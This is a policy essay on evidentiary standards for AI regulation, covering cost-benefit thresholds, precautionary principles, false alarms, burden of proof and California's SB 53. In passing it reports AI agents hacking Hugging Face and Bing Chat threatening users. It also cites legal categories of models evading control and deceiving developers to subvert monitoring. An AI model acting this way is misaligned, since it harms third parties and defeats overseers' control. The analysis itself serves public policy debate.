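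A legislator can use the same arithmetic to question a witness who dismisses such incidents. In the hypothetical case, anyone who thinks the annual risk is below 1 in 10,000 must also think each intrusion had less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of becoming a catastrophe. The witness may have good grounds for thinking so, such as separate safeguards on the most important systems, and others can then test whether those safeguards work.

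## Matching the evidence required to the cost of the measure

Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1 per cent a year can, without contradiction, support requiring developers to report serious incidents and oppose a halt to AI development, because a halt would do far more harm if the danger turned out not to exist. A legislator therefore can't judge whether there is enough evidence without first specifying the measure it has to justify.

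### A threshold for each measure

Let *p* be the probability of a catastrophe in a given year, *L* the loss it would cause, *r* the share of the risk that a measure removes and *C* what the measure costs each year. On average the measure prevents *p* × *r* × *L* of damage a year, so it pays when

*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*

Dividing both sides by *rL* gives the lowest probability at which the measure is worth its cost:

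*p* > *C* / (*rL*)

Suppose a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion and a measure removes 20 per cent of the risk, so *rL* is $2 trillion. If the measure costs $2 billion a year, it is worth its cost when the annual probability of catastrophe is above 0.1 per cent. If it costs $500 billion a year, the probability must be above 25 per cent. At a probability of 1 per cent, the cheaper measure prevents $10 of expected damage for every dollar spent, and the more expensive one prevents 4 cents.

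Giving both measures the same *r* understates the benefit of the expensive one, a halt, which should remove more risk than testing if most developers complied with it. Testing removes hardly any risk if nobody acts on the results. The table uses invented figures to show how much the difference in *r* matters.

| Measure | Annual cost | Share of risk removed | Pays above an annual probability of |
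|---|---|---|---|
| Testing and reporting, with action on the results | $2 billion | 20% | 0.1% |
| Testing and reporting, with the results mostly ignored | $2 billion | 1% | 2% |
| A halt that many developers evade | $500 billion | 20% | 25% |
| A halt that nearly all developers observe | $500 billion | 80% | 6.25% |

A measure that passes its own threshold may still be the wrong choice if a cheaper one has a larger net gain. At an annual risk of 7 per cent, the well-observed halt would prevent $560 billion of damage for a net gain of $60 billion, while testing would have a net gain of $138 billion. Moving from testing to the halt costs an extra $498 billion and removes another 60 per cent of the risk, so it is worth the extra cost only if the annual risk is above 8.3 per cent.

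Nobody has a reliable value for *p*, but people can still use the formula to work out how high *p* must be to justify a measure. An opponent of the $2 billion testing rule has to believe that the annual chance is below 1 in 1,000, or that the rule would remove much less risk than its supporters claim. A supporter of the halt has to believe that the chance is above 6 per cent. Those beliefs are easier to question than a bare estimate. If the estimates that a legislator takes seriously run from 0.2 to 5 per cent, the testing rule is justified and the halt is not at every value in that range, so the legislator does not need to settle on one estimate.

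A rule adopted at a threshold of 0.1 per cent will look unnecessary in 999 years out of 1,000, as fire insurance does to most households. The National Academies describe an early analysis of this problem by a researcher named Page, who divided substances into those that cause cancer and those that do not. A regulator can then make two mistakes, restricting a harmless substance or allowing a harmful one, and should weigh the harm each does to society. The Academies add that real problems are rarely so clear-cut, which is a good reason to include *r* in the formula and to consider several measures of different strength.

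### What a test is worth

Testing can also be worth its cost even if it doesn't reduce the risk itself, because the results may show whether a more expensive measure is necessary. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the annual probability of catastrophe is 10 per cent, and a 90 per cent chance that it is practically zero. The average is 1 per cent, which is too low to justify the $500 billion halt. A perfect test would have a 10 per cent chance of revealing the danger, in which case the halt would prevent $800 billion of expected damage, for a net gain of $300 billion. Averaged over both possibilities, the test is worth up to $30 billion a year.

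Real tests make mistakes. If this one detected a real danger 80 per cent of the time and raised a false alarm 2 per cent of the time, it would be worth about $15 billion. If it raised a false alarm 10 per cent of the time instead, more than half of its positive results would be wrong. A positive result would then not justify ordering the halt, so the test would be worth nothing to a legislator making that decision.

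Zoe Lofgren complained that SB 1047 came before any accepted test for dangerous models, and the best version of her complaint is that a costly restriction needs an accurate trigger. But a positive result from even the poor test would raise the estimated risk from 1 per cent to nearly 5 per cent, which could justify a much less costly measure than a halt. The possible value of an accurate test is also a reason to fund its development.

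### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

*A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and sixteen other researchers, says that if legislators want "highly committal policy", the risks it addresses should meet a high evidentiary standard. This is close to what the formula implies, taking "highly committal" to mean a high cost that is hard to reverse. People who quote the article against every AI rule have missed that the high standard applies only to highly committal policy.

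Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, gave the fullest reply. They complain that the 2024 article offers legislators very little to do in the meantime. It sets four milestones:

- a classification of the ways AI could cause harm;
- research on the marginal risk of each, meaning the risk that AI adds to what existing technology already makes possible;
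- a classification of possible policies;
- a plan that matches policies to different conditions in society.

Casper and colleagues find these milestones easy to agree with but too vague to use, because nobody could tell when researchers had reached them. For example, a public database of AI risks already existed and arguably met the first milestone. The article also called for testing, incident reporting and a registry, but did not specify what regulators should do about any of them.

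They also object that five of the seventeen authors had ties to companies that AI rules might affect, including Meta and Databricks, and did not disclose them in the article. Readers should have had that information. The undisclosed ties are a reason to check the argument more carefully, but they don't affect whether costly rules need strong evidence.

Casper and his co-authors make a weaker point with a quiz. They print three calls for more evidence and ask readers to guess which came from a doctor defending tobacco in 1965, which from a sceptic about climate change in 1990 and which from a letter about AI that Lofgren and other members of Congress signed in 2024. The three sound alike, but calls for evidence sound much alike whether the hazard is large or imaginary, so a legislator can't use the resemblance to judge whether a hazard is real.

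The gap between the two groups had narrowed by July 2025, when Bommasani and nineteen colleagues published a new paper in the journal *Science*. In Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025), an interview about the paper, Bommasani explained that its main idea was for policy to speed up the production of evidence, so that a lack of it does not paralyse governments. He acknowledged that people had used the desire for evidence to obstruct regulation. He wanted developers to disclose more about how they reduce risks, outsiders to test models before release, and the law to protect researchers who test them in good faith.

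Casper and colleagues want nearly all of this too, but they would have the law require outside testing, whereas Bommasani suggests in Stanford HAI's interview that governments could give developers incentives to accept it. Bommasani also treats the gaps in the evidence mainly as a problem for science to solve with the help of policy, while Casper and his co-authors think the companies responsible for the gaps often benefit from them.

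Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz whom Casper and colleagues also quote, disagrees with both groups. He would leave regulation as it is until researchers understand the marginal risks of AI. He makes no exception for rules that impose little burden, so his standard could block rules that would help researchers measure those risks.

The formula should use marginal risk, which is the risk that AI adds. Suppose that the chance of a devastating pandemic is 1 per cent a year without AI and 1.2 per cent with it, and that the pandemic would cause $10 trillion of damage. A rule that removes 20 per cent of AI's contribution prevents an expected 0.2 per cent × 20 per cent × $10 trillion, or $4 billion, of damage a year. Someone who mistakenly applied the 20 per cent to the whole risk would get $24 billion. Casper and colleagues note that any estimate of the marginal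 risk of future systems is partly speculative, so a legislator who insists on a firm figure may be waiting for one that researchers cannot supply.

### Process rules and substantive rules

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their AI systems, from process rules, which limit how they do it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts on the packet is a process rule. In SB 1047, the duties to write a safety protocol and report incidents were process rules, and the ban on releasing a model that carried an unreasonable risk was substantive.

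They accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, though not always a decisive one. For process rules they draw the opposite conclusion. If nobody knows how dangerous the models are, that is a reason to make developers look and to let others see what they find. Their paper lists 15 such measures, none of which depends on a view about which AI risk is most serious. They include:

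- registering frontier models with the government;
- internal and independent risk assessments;
- reports on how people use a model after its release, and on serious incidents;
- records of security measures, computing power and procedures for shutting a model down;
- protection for whistleblowers;
- power for courts to compare a developer's safety records with those of its competitors.

By their count, as of February 2025 the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15, and the United States had fully adopted one, a government institute to study AI.

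The argument for requiring these records is that developers have incentives not to create them or publish them voluntarily. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, a web assistant that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published an account of the decisions behind it. Casper and colleagues also quote legal advice warning companies that an engineer's email about a possible defect can help the other side win a lawsuit. A company that follows such advice will avoid writing down concerns about defects. If legislators then refuse to act without documented evidence, companies benefit from documenting less.

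This is a strong argument for a duty to keep records, but it is less conclusive for everything else on the list. Casper and colleagues call the downside of registration "practically negligible", because the worst outcome is that some companies do unnecessary paperwork. That is plausible, but an independent assessment that delayed every release by six months could cost far more than a narrow ban on one dangerous use. Legislators should look at what each rule would cost, because its category is only a rough guide.

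The same reasoning applies to one of Governor Newsom's objections to SB 1047, that it selected models by their cost and size. Casper and colleagues agree that cost and computing power are poor indicators of danger, but argue that a poor indicator does little harm if it only triggers a requirement to register. They too would want a careful analysis of costs and benefits for a rule that stops a company from releasing its product.

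Opponents of process rules say these rules will lead to heavier ones. Casper and colleagues concede that this could happen, but only if the information persuades legislators, which they consider the purpose of evidence-based policy. That answer assumes legislators will interpret the evidence well. Once a reporting system exists, a government can also easily add restrictions to it, whether or not the reports support them. The objection would be stronger if opponents named a finding they would accept as grounds for a heavier rule.

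### Evidence beyond observed harms

In the June 2025 California report that Newsom commissioned after his veto, Bommasani and colleagues reject the demand for observed casualties. They write that evidence-based policymaking includes theoretical prediction and scientific reasoning as well as observations of harm that has already happened. They point out that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict reliably that it would cause extensive harm.

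They name two sources of such evidence. One is comparison with earlier cases, such as the regulation of tobacco and energy. The other is modelling, simulation and adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a system fail. They note that people in medicine often reserve the word "evidence" for results from randomised trials. They use a broader definition for AI because the science of evaluating it is immature.

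Fei-Fei Li, one of the report's three leaders, and Bommasani had both co-written the 2024 article advocating a high evidentiary standard. So the best-known advocates of evidence-based AI policy do not demand observed casualties as proof, and a witness who cites them in support of that demand has misread them.

The nuclear example is an easy case, because physicists understand bombs far better than anyone yet understands AI. Bommasani and colleagues report that experts who look at the same partial evidence about AI-enabled attacks and loss of control make very different predictions, from harm to society within months to nothing for decades. For these risks, they recommend rules that produce better evidence, such as transparency requirements and reporting of harmful events. They take no position on any particular bill and do not say how much modelling would justify a restriction. The threshold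 formula can help answer that question, but only after someone has estimated the restriction's cost and how much risk it would remove.

### When the loss has no limit

The formula works poorly when *L* is enormous. American agencies value the prevention of one death at roughly $10 million. At that rate, the deaths of 8 billion people would be a loss of $80,000 trillion, hundreds of times what the world produces in a year. Experienced forecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a 0.38 per cent chance of extinction by AI by 2100, or about 0.005 per cent a year. Even at that probability, the formula implies that the well-observed halt would prevent about $3 trillion of damage a year, six times its cost.

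If extinction counts as an unlimited loss, because it would also prevent all future lives, then any probability of extinction above zero justifies any measure that reduces that probability. The formula then has the same faults as Matthew Tokson's maximin rule. It gives the same weight to a made-up story as to a warning based on tests, and it can't be used to decide whether to halt when a halt might also lead to extinction, for instance by preventing the invention of a treatment for a fatal pandemic.

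One reply is to restrict what counts as a reason for precaution. Precautionary principles hold that officials may, or should, act against a hazard before science has established the harm. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (2017) quotes a version under which governments should phase out or significantly restrict activities, but only those with a "scientifically plausible mechanism" leading to catastrophe. On the usual view, such principles apply only where nobody can assign probabilities or make accurate predictions, which is roughly where the formula fails.

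Nassim Taleb and several co-authors proposed a similar limit in 2014. They would reserve the precautionary principle for harms that can spread through a whole system and end in irreversible ruin, because later gains cannot make up for ruin. Suppose a gambler stakes everything in each round, with a 99 per cent chance of gaining a tenth and a 1 per cent chance of losing it all. Each bet is good on average, but the gambler has a 63 per cent chance of being bankrupt after 100 rounds. Likewise, accepting a 1 per cent chance of extinction every year is intolerable, even though the risk may look tolerable in any one year.

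Requiring a plausible mechanism excludes made-up stories but leaves a lot of room for dispute, because "plausible" may refer to a whole path to disaster or only to its first few steps. Harold Johnston's mistaken warning about supersonic airliners would have met the requirement. The principle also prescribes a significant restriction regardless of whether it costs a million dollars or a trillion.

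*Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* also distinguishes principles that select a policy from principles that only set conditions on how officials choose one. The second kind is easier to defend for AI. When a catastrophe has a plausible mechanism, a legislature could require developers to investigate it and officials to consider the results, without committing in advance to a ban.

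We can also compare measures against extinction without putting a price on extinction, by calculating how much of the risk each one removes per dollar. In the invented example, testing removes 10 per cent of the risk for each billion dollars spent, and the halt removes 0.16 per cent. This comparison does not show how much a society should spend in total, but it suggests where to spend first.

### The victims of precaution

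The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) makes the most influential objection to precautionary principles. He argues that every option carries risks, including regulation, so a principle that forbids creating risks would forbid regulation, inaction and everything in between. He thinks people believe the principle guides them because they notice only some of the risks involved.

For AI, *C* therefore has to include more than companies' expenses. If a halt delayed medical advances that would have saved 50,000 lives a year, that loss alone would add $500 billion a year to *C*, at $10 million per life. These victims would be as real as the victims of a catastrophe but much harder to identify, because nobody can say which patients an uninvented drug would have cured. A legislator who doesn't require observed casualties as proof of AI hazards cannot consistently require them as proof of harm from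 regulation. Claims of lost benefits need the same scrutiny as claims of danger, and should come with a mechanism and an estimate of how much the rule would delay those benefits.

Hansen and Tickner's 2013 study for the European Environment Agency, *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, describes a case that regulators handled well. In the 1970s American scientists found that nitrites, which manufacturers use to cure bacon and other meat, react in the body to form chemicals that cause cancer. But nitrites also prevent botulism, an often fatal form of food poisoning, and no single substitute did everything they did. In 1978, rather than ban nitrites, regulators ordered producers to use less of them and to add an ingredient, such as vitamin C, that blocks the harmful reaction. Within about a year after monitoring began, nearly all bacon had no measurable amounts of the cancer-causing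 chemicals.

Sunstein's objection defeats a principle that considers only one side. It is much weaker against a comparison of both sides, which is what the formula is for. It also doesn't apply to most process rules, such as a duty to report incidents, because they are unlikely to delay a cure. The objection is strongest against a halt, but supporters of a halt can reply that an AI catastrophe would also end the medical research.

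### When waiting cannot be undone

The formula covers one year at a time, so it leaves out the lasting effect of delaying a measure that works better if a government adopts it early. Suppose a rule removes 20 per cent of the risk if it takes effect before a dangerous model is available to download, but only 5 per cent afterwards, because nobody can recall the copies. The annual probability of a catastrophe is 1 per cent, the loss from one would be $10 trillion, and the rule costs $2 billion a year. A legislature that waits a year for better evidence saves $2 billion and gives up $20 billion of expected protection. If the model is released during that year, the legislature also loses $15 billion of expected protection in every later year.

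Rules can also be hard to reverse. Bommasani and colleagues use the history of the internet to show that early technical choices persist long after people notice their risks, and conclude that governments should think about safety early. The same history could be a reason for caution about early rules, which may also persist after people notice they were mistaken. In 1968 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) withdrew its permission to sterilise canned bacon with radiation, after studies found ill effects in animals fed irradiated food. It began to approve new uses again only in the 1980s, by which time researchers had concluded that irradiated food was safe.

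Whether irreversibility favours acting or waiting therefore depends on which mistake is easier to correct. A government can repeal a reporting requirement and lose little except the money already spent. It might also be able to end a halt, but by then the affected researchers and companies could have moved abroad. Hansen and Tickner recommend that a government adopting a precautionary rule plan from the start to re-evaluate it, so that officials can change it as they learn more.

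### The record of false alarms

People who oppose early rules often argue that precaution has a poor record, citing past scares that came to nothing. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, set out to check such lists. They searched books and papers, interviewed experts from industry, universities and campaign groups, and collected 88 cases that somebody had described as unnecessary regulation. Hansen and Tickner's 2013 study for the European Environment Agency gives the full results.

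They counted a case as a false alarm only if it met two conditions. Regulators had to have acted against the suspected risk, and later science had to show with at least "high confidence", which they put at 67 per cent or more, that the risk was not there. A count of the cases in their list gives these totals:

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| Scientists had not settled the matter | 32 | Mobile phones and cancer |
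| People raised an alarm, but regulators did not act | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would have increased another | 6 | Nitrites in meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu |

Besides swine flu, the false alarms were a warning label on the sweetener saccharin, which causes bladder cancer in rats but apparently not in people, the FDA's reluctance to approve irradiated food, and a decision to plant extra maize in 1971 to offset losses from a crop disease that did far less damage than expected.

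The swine flu case shows that a measure can be reasonable when officials adopt it and still turn out badly. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at a base in New Jersey fell ill with a flu virus similar to the one that killed at least 40 million people in 1918 and 1919. One soldier died. President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country and asked Congress for $135 million. The epidemic never came, and officials suspended the programme in December because a rare nerve disease was appearing more often among vaccinated people. By then about 40 million people had received the vaccine, and the government had received reports of 107 cases, including six deaths.

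A flu pandemic in 1957 had cost the United States an estimated $7 billion. If vaccination could have prevented half of such a loss, spending $135 million would have been worthwhile at any probability above about 4 per cent. Many of the country's flu experts believed the risk was higher than that, since every new strain they knew of had caused a major epidemic. The officials' clearer mistake was to neglect a cheaper option. One member of the advisory committee had suggested producing the vaccine and storing it until there were more signs of an epidemic. The committee never properly discussed this, though a few members considered it privately and decided that distribution would take too long. Storing the vaccine would have delayed vaccination if the flu had returned, but the flu did not return, and people would have been spared the side effects.

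Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms "is misplaced", but their evidence does not support so broad a claim. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objects that the original study called many risks real although nobody had demonstrated any harm. He writes that it sometimes treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values and sometimes treated ambiguous statistical associations as proven causes. Such criteria would make false alarms hard to find even if there were many.

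The definition has a similar effect. Scientists can rarely show with high confidence that something is harmless. According to Hansen and Tickner, the international agency that classifies causes of cancer had classified only one substance as probably not causing it. Many actual false alarms may therefore be among the 32 unsettled cases. Excluding the other categories of mistaken claims leaves 64 cases, of which between 4 and 36 (6 to 56 per cent) could be false alarms, depending on how the unsettled ones turn out.

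The definition also excludes alarms that do harm without any regulation. The MMR scare led British parents to refuse a useful vaccine for their children, yet it does not count as a false alarm because health agencies kept recommending the vaccine.

The way the cases were selected is a more basic problem. Most came from a handful of books and articles by critics of regulation, who picked famous disputes. Nobody drew a random sample of precautionary rules, so "four out of 88" is not the rate at which such rules prove unnecessary. Wiener, a law professor who compared American and European regulation, makes the general point that describing an overall pattern requires a representative sample of cases.

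The collections of late warnings have the same weakness. The European Environment Agency reports that only five of the 34 case studies in its two volumes describe precautionary action. The editors mostly looked for hazards on which governments had acted too late, so comparing those cases with the four false alarms does not show which mistake governments make more often.

The review is still useful to a legislator who hears a list of past scares. Critics of regulation chose these 88 cases as their best examples, yet in at least a few dozen the risk was real or regulators had never acted. That is a reason to check each item on such a list before relying on it.

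Even a perfect count would not settle how much precaution is right, because a good rule against a rare disaster may never prevent anything in the lifetime of the people who voted for it. They can, however, control how much damage each false alarm does. Hansen and Tickner found that the false alarms over saccharin and irradiated food did little damage because alternatives were available, such as other sweeteners and better hygiene in food factories.

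## Deciding who must prove what, and writing it into rules

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. They feared that cold would stiffen the rubber O-rings sealing the boosters' joints and let hot gas escape. They expected the rings to be at about 29°F (−2°C). On the coldest earlier launch, at 53°F (12°C), gas had got past a seal.

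NASA's managers objected that the evidence was inconclusive, and they had a point, because gas had also got past a seal on a launch at 75°F. Thiokol's managers conferred in private for half an hour, then overruled their engineers and recommended a launch. A seal failed, and all seven crew members died.

Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, told the presidential commission on the Challenger accident that he and his colleagues had been expected to prove "beyond a shadow of a doubt" that the launch was unsafe. Normally a contractor had to show that its rocket was ready to fly. Robert Lund, Thiokol's head of engineering, gave similar testimony, though NASA's managers denied putting pressure on the company. The evidence available the evening before the launch did not establish whether it was safe. Under the normal rule the launch would have been delayed, but it went ahead because the burden of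 proof had moved to the engineers.

The burden of proof also affects who looks for evidence. The engineers' charts covered only flights with damaged seals, which showed no clear link between damage and temperature. The commission later added the flights without damage. Seals were damaged on 3 of 20 flights at 66°F or above, and on all four flights at 63°F or below. If temperature made no difference, the chance that all four cold flights would be among the seven with damaged seals is about 1 in 300. That overstates the evidence a little, since the commission chose the dividing line after seeing the results. But anyone required to show that the seals worked in the cold would have had a strong reason to make this comparison before the launch.

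A short delay would have done little harm compared with the loss of a shuttle and its crew, so it was reasonable to make those who wanted to launch prove their case. But a rule that any engineer's doubt stops a launch would have grounded the shuttle forever. Legislators therefore have to decide both who must supply proof and how much is enough.

### Two American rulings

In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA*, manufacturers asked a federal appeals court to strike down limits on lead in petrol that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had first proposed in 1972. The Clean Air Act let the agency control a fuel additive if its emissions "will endanger" public health, and the manufacturers argued that this required proof of actual harm. A panel of three judges set the limits aside, but in March 1976 the full court upheld them by five votes to four.

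Judge J. Skelly Wright wrote that endangering someone is less than harming them, so the agency could act before the harm occurred. It could draw conclusions from incomplete data and from relationships that scientists suspected but had not fully established, though it had to explain its reasoning and could not act on guesses. Wright also held that the agency did not need to show a fixed probability of harm, because a small risk of a great harm can endanger the public as much as a large risk of a lesser one. The threshold formula, in which a larger loss lowers the probability needed to justify a measure, expresses the same idea.

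The Supreme Court was more demanding in 1980, when it struck down OSHA's workplace limit of 1 part per million for benzene. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for a plurality of the justices, held that OSHA first had to show that the existing limit of 10 parts per million left workers facing a significant risk. His opinion contains two separate standards:

- *How large the risk must be.* Stevens gave no exact figure. He thought that a 1 in a billion chance of dying of cancer from drinking chlorinated water was clearly not significant, while a 1 in 1,000 chance of death from breathing petrol vapour might well be.
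- *How sure the agency must be.* It had to show that a significant risk was more likely than not. It did not need anything close to scientific certainty, and it could make cautious assumptions where the science was unsettled.

Under this ruling, an agency does not have to show that any particular worker will probably die. It meets both standards if it shows a 60 per cent chance that a chemical kills at least 1 in 1,000 of the people exposed to it. OSHA eventually estimated that benzene would cause about 95 extra leukaemia deaths per 1,000 workers exposed at the old limit throughout their careers.

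Justice Thurgood Marshall objected in dissent that the ruling made workers bear the burden of medical uncertainty. He was right that workers bear it while an agency gathers its evidence, which took seven more years for benzene. But the ruling also protects people from expensive rules against trivial risks, and OSHA was eventually able to make the estimate Stevens asked for.

Neither ruling supports demanding casualties as proof, but the rulings don't settle the matter for AI, because the judges were interpreting particular statutes and both hazards had already made people ill at higher doses. A legislature writing a new law can choose either standard. Based on the evidence from 2026, a regulator could probably show that intrusions by AI agents are a significant risk by Stevens's test. It would have much more trouble showing this for an AI-assisted pandemic, for which nobody has an estimate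 like the one for benzene.

### Making developers prove their case first

In both disputes the government had to justify restricting a product already in use. American drug law instead puts the burden of proof on the manufacturer. In 1937 a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people, and the following year Congress required manufacturers to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug.

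In September 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, found the evidence of safety inadequate and kept asking for more. More than a year passed before doctors in Germany and Australia linked the drug to severe birth defects. Kelsey had not predicted the defects, but she didn't need to, because the company had to show that the drug was safe.

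Even drug companies do not have to prove that a product is harmless. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a particular side effect, its true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, by the rule of three. Regulators weigh the remaining risk against the benefit to patients and keep monitoring the drug after approval. They can do this because the controlled trial is an accepted test and because drugs usually harm people one at a time. Frontier models have no accepted test, and their worst possible harms would affect many people at once.

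A safety case is a more flexible way to put the burden on developers. It is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. Britain required them for offshore oil platforms after an explosion on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988. The operator chooses the argument, and the regulator examines it. For an AI model, the argument might run like this:

1. *Claim.* Releasing this model will not give novices significant help in making a dangerous virus.
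2. *Argument.* Either the model lacks the necessary ability, or its safeguards will stop people from using it.
3. *Evidence.* An uplift trial supports the claim about ability, and attempts by outside experts to defeat the safeguards support the claim about protection.
4. *Limits.* The case no longer holds if the developer gives the model new tools, or if someone publishes a reliable way around the safeguards.

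OpenAI proposed using safety cases in September 2026. How far a safety case shifts the burden of proof onto the developer depends on who judges it. A developer that both writes the case and decides whether it is good enough loses nothing when the evidence is weak.

An outside judge may not be enough. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer had prepared a safety case for the aircraft, and an independent adviser had reviewed it. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, found it full of errors. The people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for about 30 years without a disaster of that kind, so they treated the safety case as paperwork rather than as a test of that assumption.

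### Who should bear the burden

The most practical argument for placing the burden of proof on AI developers is that they have the information. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI gave a few outside investigators access to its records, but the investigators agreed not to examine whether the company had acted properly on what it knew, according to Mission Local. A legislature that had to prove its case would depend on evidence that developers control.

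Developers also gain from taking the risk and would bear only part of the loss. If a company worth $1 trillion caused $10 trillion of damage, its owners could lose at most a tenth of that, and everyone else would bear the rest. The threat of lawsuits therefore gives developers too little reason to guard against the largest disasters, although it can work well for smaller ones. In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI to hold it responsible for cyberattacks by its agents, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

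Consent also matters. Unlike a patient in a drug trial, Hugging Face was never asked for its consent. But people routinely impose small risks on strangers, for example by driving, and no society could require everyone's agreement to each one. Lack of consent matters most when the risk is large and the people exposed to it get little in return. Many people exposed to AI also benefit from it, which weakens the argument, but they still didn't choose how much risk to accept.

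Developers can fairly complain that no number of tests can show that a model will never contribute to a catastrophe. This is a good objection to a rule that requires proof of safety, but not to a rule that requires a specific result, such as evidence that a model cannot break out of a given environment with given tools in a given time. The same objection applies to people who demand casualties as proof, because it is just as impossible for a legislature to prove that a catastrophe is coming before it happens.

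Delay is the more serious objection, because people can die when a useful model is held back, just as they can when a useful drug is. Heavy burdens can also protect large companies from smaller rivals. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, the state's current law on frontier models, which the company had once fought, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The request may have been sincere, since it came a month after the company learned that its models had hacked Hugging Face (Fortune, 2026). But a company may still gain from a rule that it can easily afford to follow and its competitors can't.

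Some lawyers try to settle who bears the burden of proof with the precautionary principle. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that it is a general principle of international law and that, together with the right to life, it obliges states to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. The paper also acknowledges that lawyers still dispute the principle's exact legal content. The principle is a good answer to a demand for observed casualties, but it leaves most of the burden of proof unassigned. A state could meet such an obligation by funding research, requiring tests or banning frontier models, and the principle does not specify how much evidence each would need.

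It is probably fairest to divide the burden of proof. Courts already distinguish the duty to produce evidence from the risk of losing if the evidence is inconclusive. Developers should nearly always have to produce evidence about their own models, because they can do so most easily. Who should lose when that evidence is inconclusive depends on how much harm each mistake would do. If tests have shown that a model has a dangerous ability, and a few weeks' delay would let its developer check the safeguards, the developer should have to wait. A government that wants to stop all frontier development for years should have to prove that the halt is justified.

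In November 2026, California published recommendations that would let officials order a model shut down if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk that people would lose control of the model. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, the order would take effect at once, and the developer could challenge it in court. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift the order when the danger passed. The state would need strong evidence but would not have to show that anyone had died, and the developer would bear the losses from a mistaken order until a judge ruled. The legislature has not adopted the proposal.

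### Saying in advance what would change your mind

Before the evidence arrives, a legislator can ask both sides what finding short of a catastrophe would change their minds. An opponent of mandatory safeguards against AI-assisted pathogens might agree to support them if a trial with 500 novices showed that a current model at least doubled their success rate. A supporter might agree to let the safeguards lapse if two such trials in a row, each with new models, found no increase of that size.

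Probability theory puts a limit on what either side can claim. Suppose the opponent thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that current models double a novice's success. She expects the trial to have a 20 per cent chance of a positive result, and says that such a result would raise her belief to 40 per cent. Her belief after a negative result, *x*, must then satisfy

20% × 40% + 80% × *x* = 10%

so *x* is 2.5 per cent. If a positive result would make her more worried, a negative one has to make her less worried. The same is true of the supporter, who cannot treat an alarming trial as confirmation and dismiss a reassuring one as irrelevant.

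The two changes need not be equal. If she thought a positive result had only a 1 per cent chance, a negative one would lower her belief from 10 per cent to 9.7. For the same reason, a year without incident is only weak evidence of safety.

A commitment of this kind is worth little if it is vague or if whoever made it also judges whether the condition has been met. For 14 years after its promise about CFCs, DuPont decided for itself what counted as credible evidence. A useful commitment specifies the measurement, the people who will make it, the date and the action that follows.

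People also cannot name in advance every finding that would change their minds. In 2025 hardly anyone would have listed 1,200 isolated test agents setting up a message board. People should be free to respond to evidence they did not foresee, but not to use that freedom to go back on what they promised. A sceptic can also defeat the exercise by naming a test that nobody could run, and a developer can train a model to do well on the test that was named.

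The request should not be used to trap people whose objection was never about evidence, such as those who think only Congress should regulate AI. They can reasonably answer that no trial result would matter. A person who says that only a catastrophe would persuade them has at least made the demand explicit, so others can ask how anyone would act on that answer.

### Death counts in American AI laws

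Casualty demands can also enter a law through its definitions, sometimes when the law looks precautionary. To identify one, the reader has to work out when the duty begins, because a statute can mention a number of deaths without requiring that anyone has already died. Words such as "could" and "risk" usually refer to a harm that someone foresees, while "results in", "causing" and "leads to" usually mean that the harm must already have happened.

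SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, contains both kinds of language. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so in one of three ways:

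- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The figure of 50 describes the size of the disaster that developers must consider, and the main duties apply even if no one has died. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. They must summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from their internal use of models. They may not make materially false statements about any of this.

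The law's duty to report a "critical safety incident" is different. An incident must fit one of four descriptions:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, or alters or copies them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
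4. A model deceives its developer in order to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to produce such behaviour.

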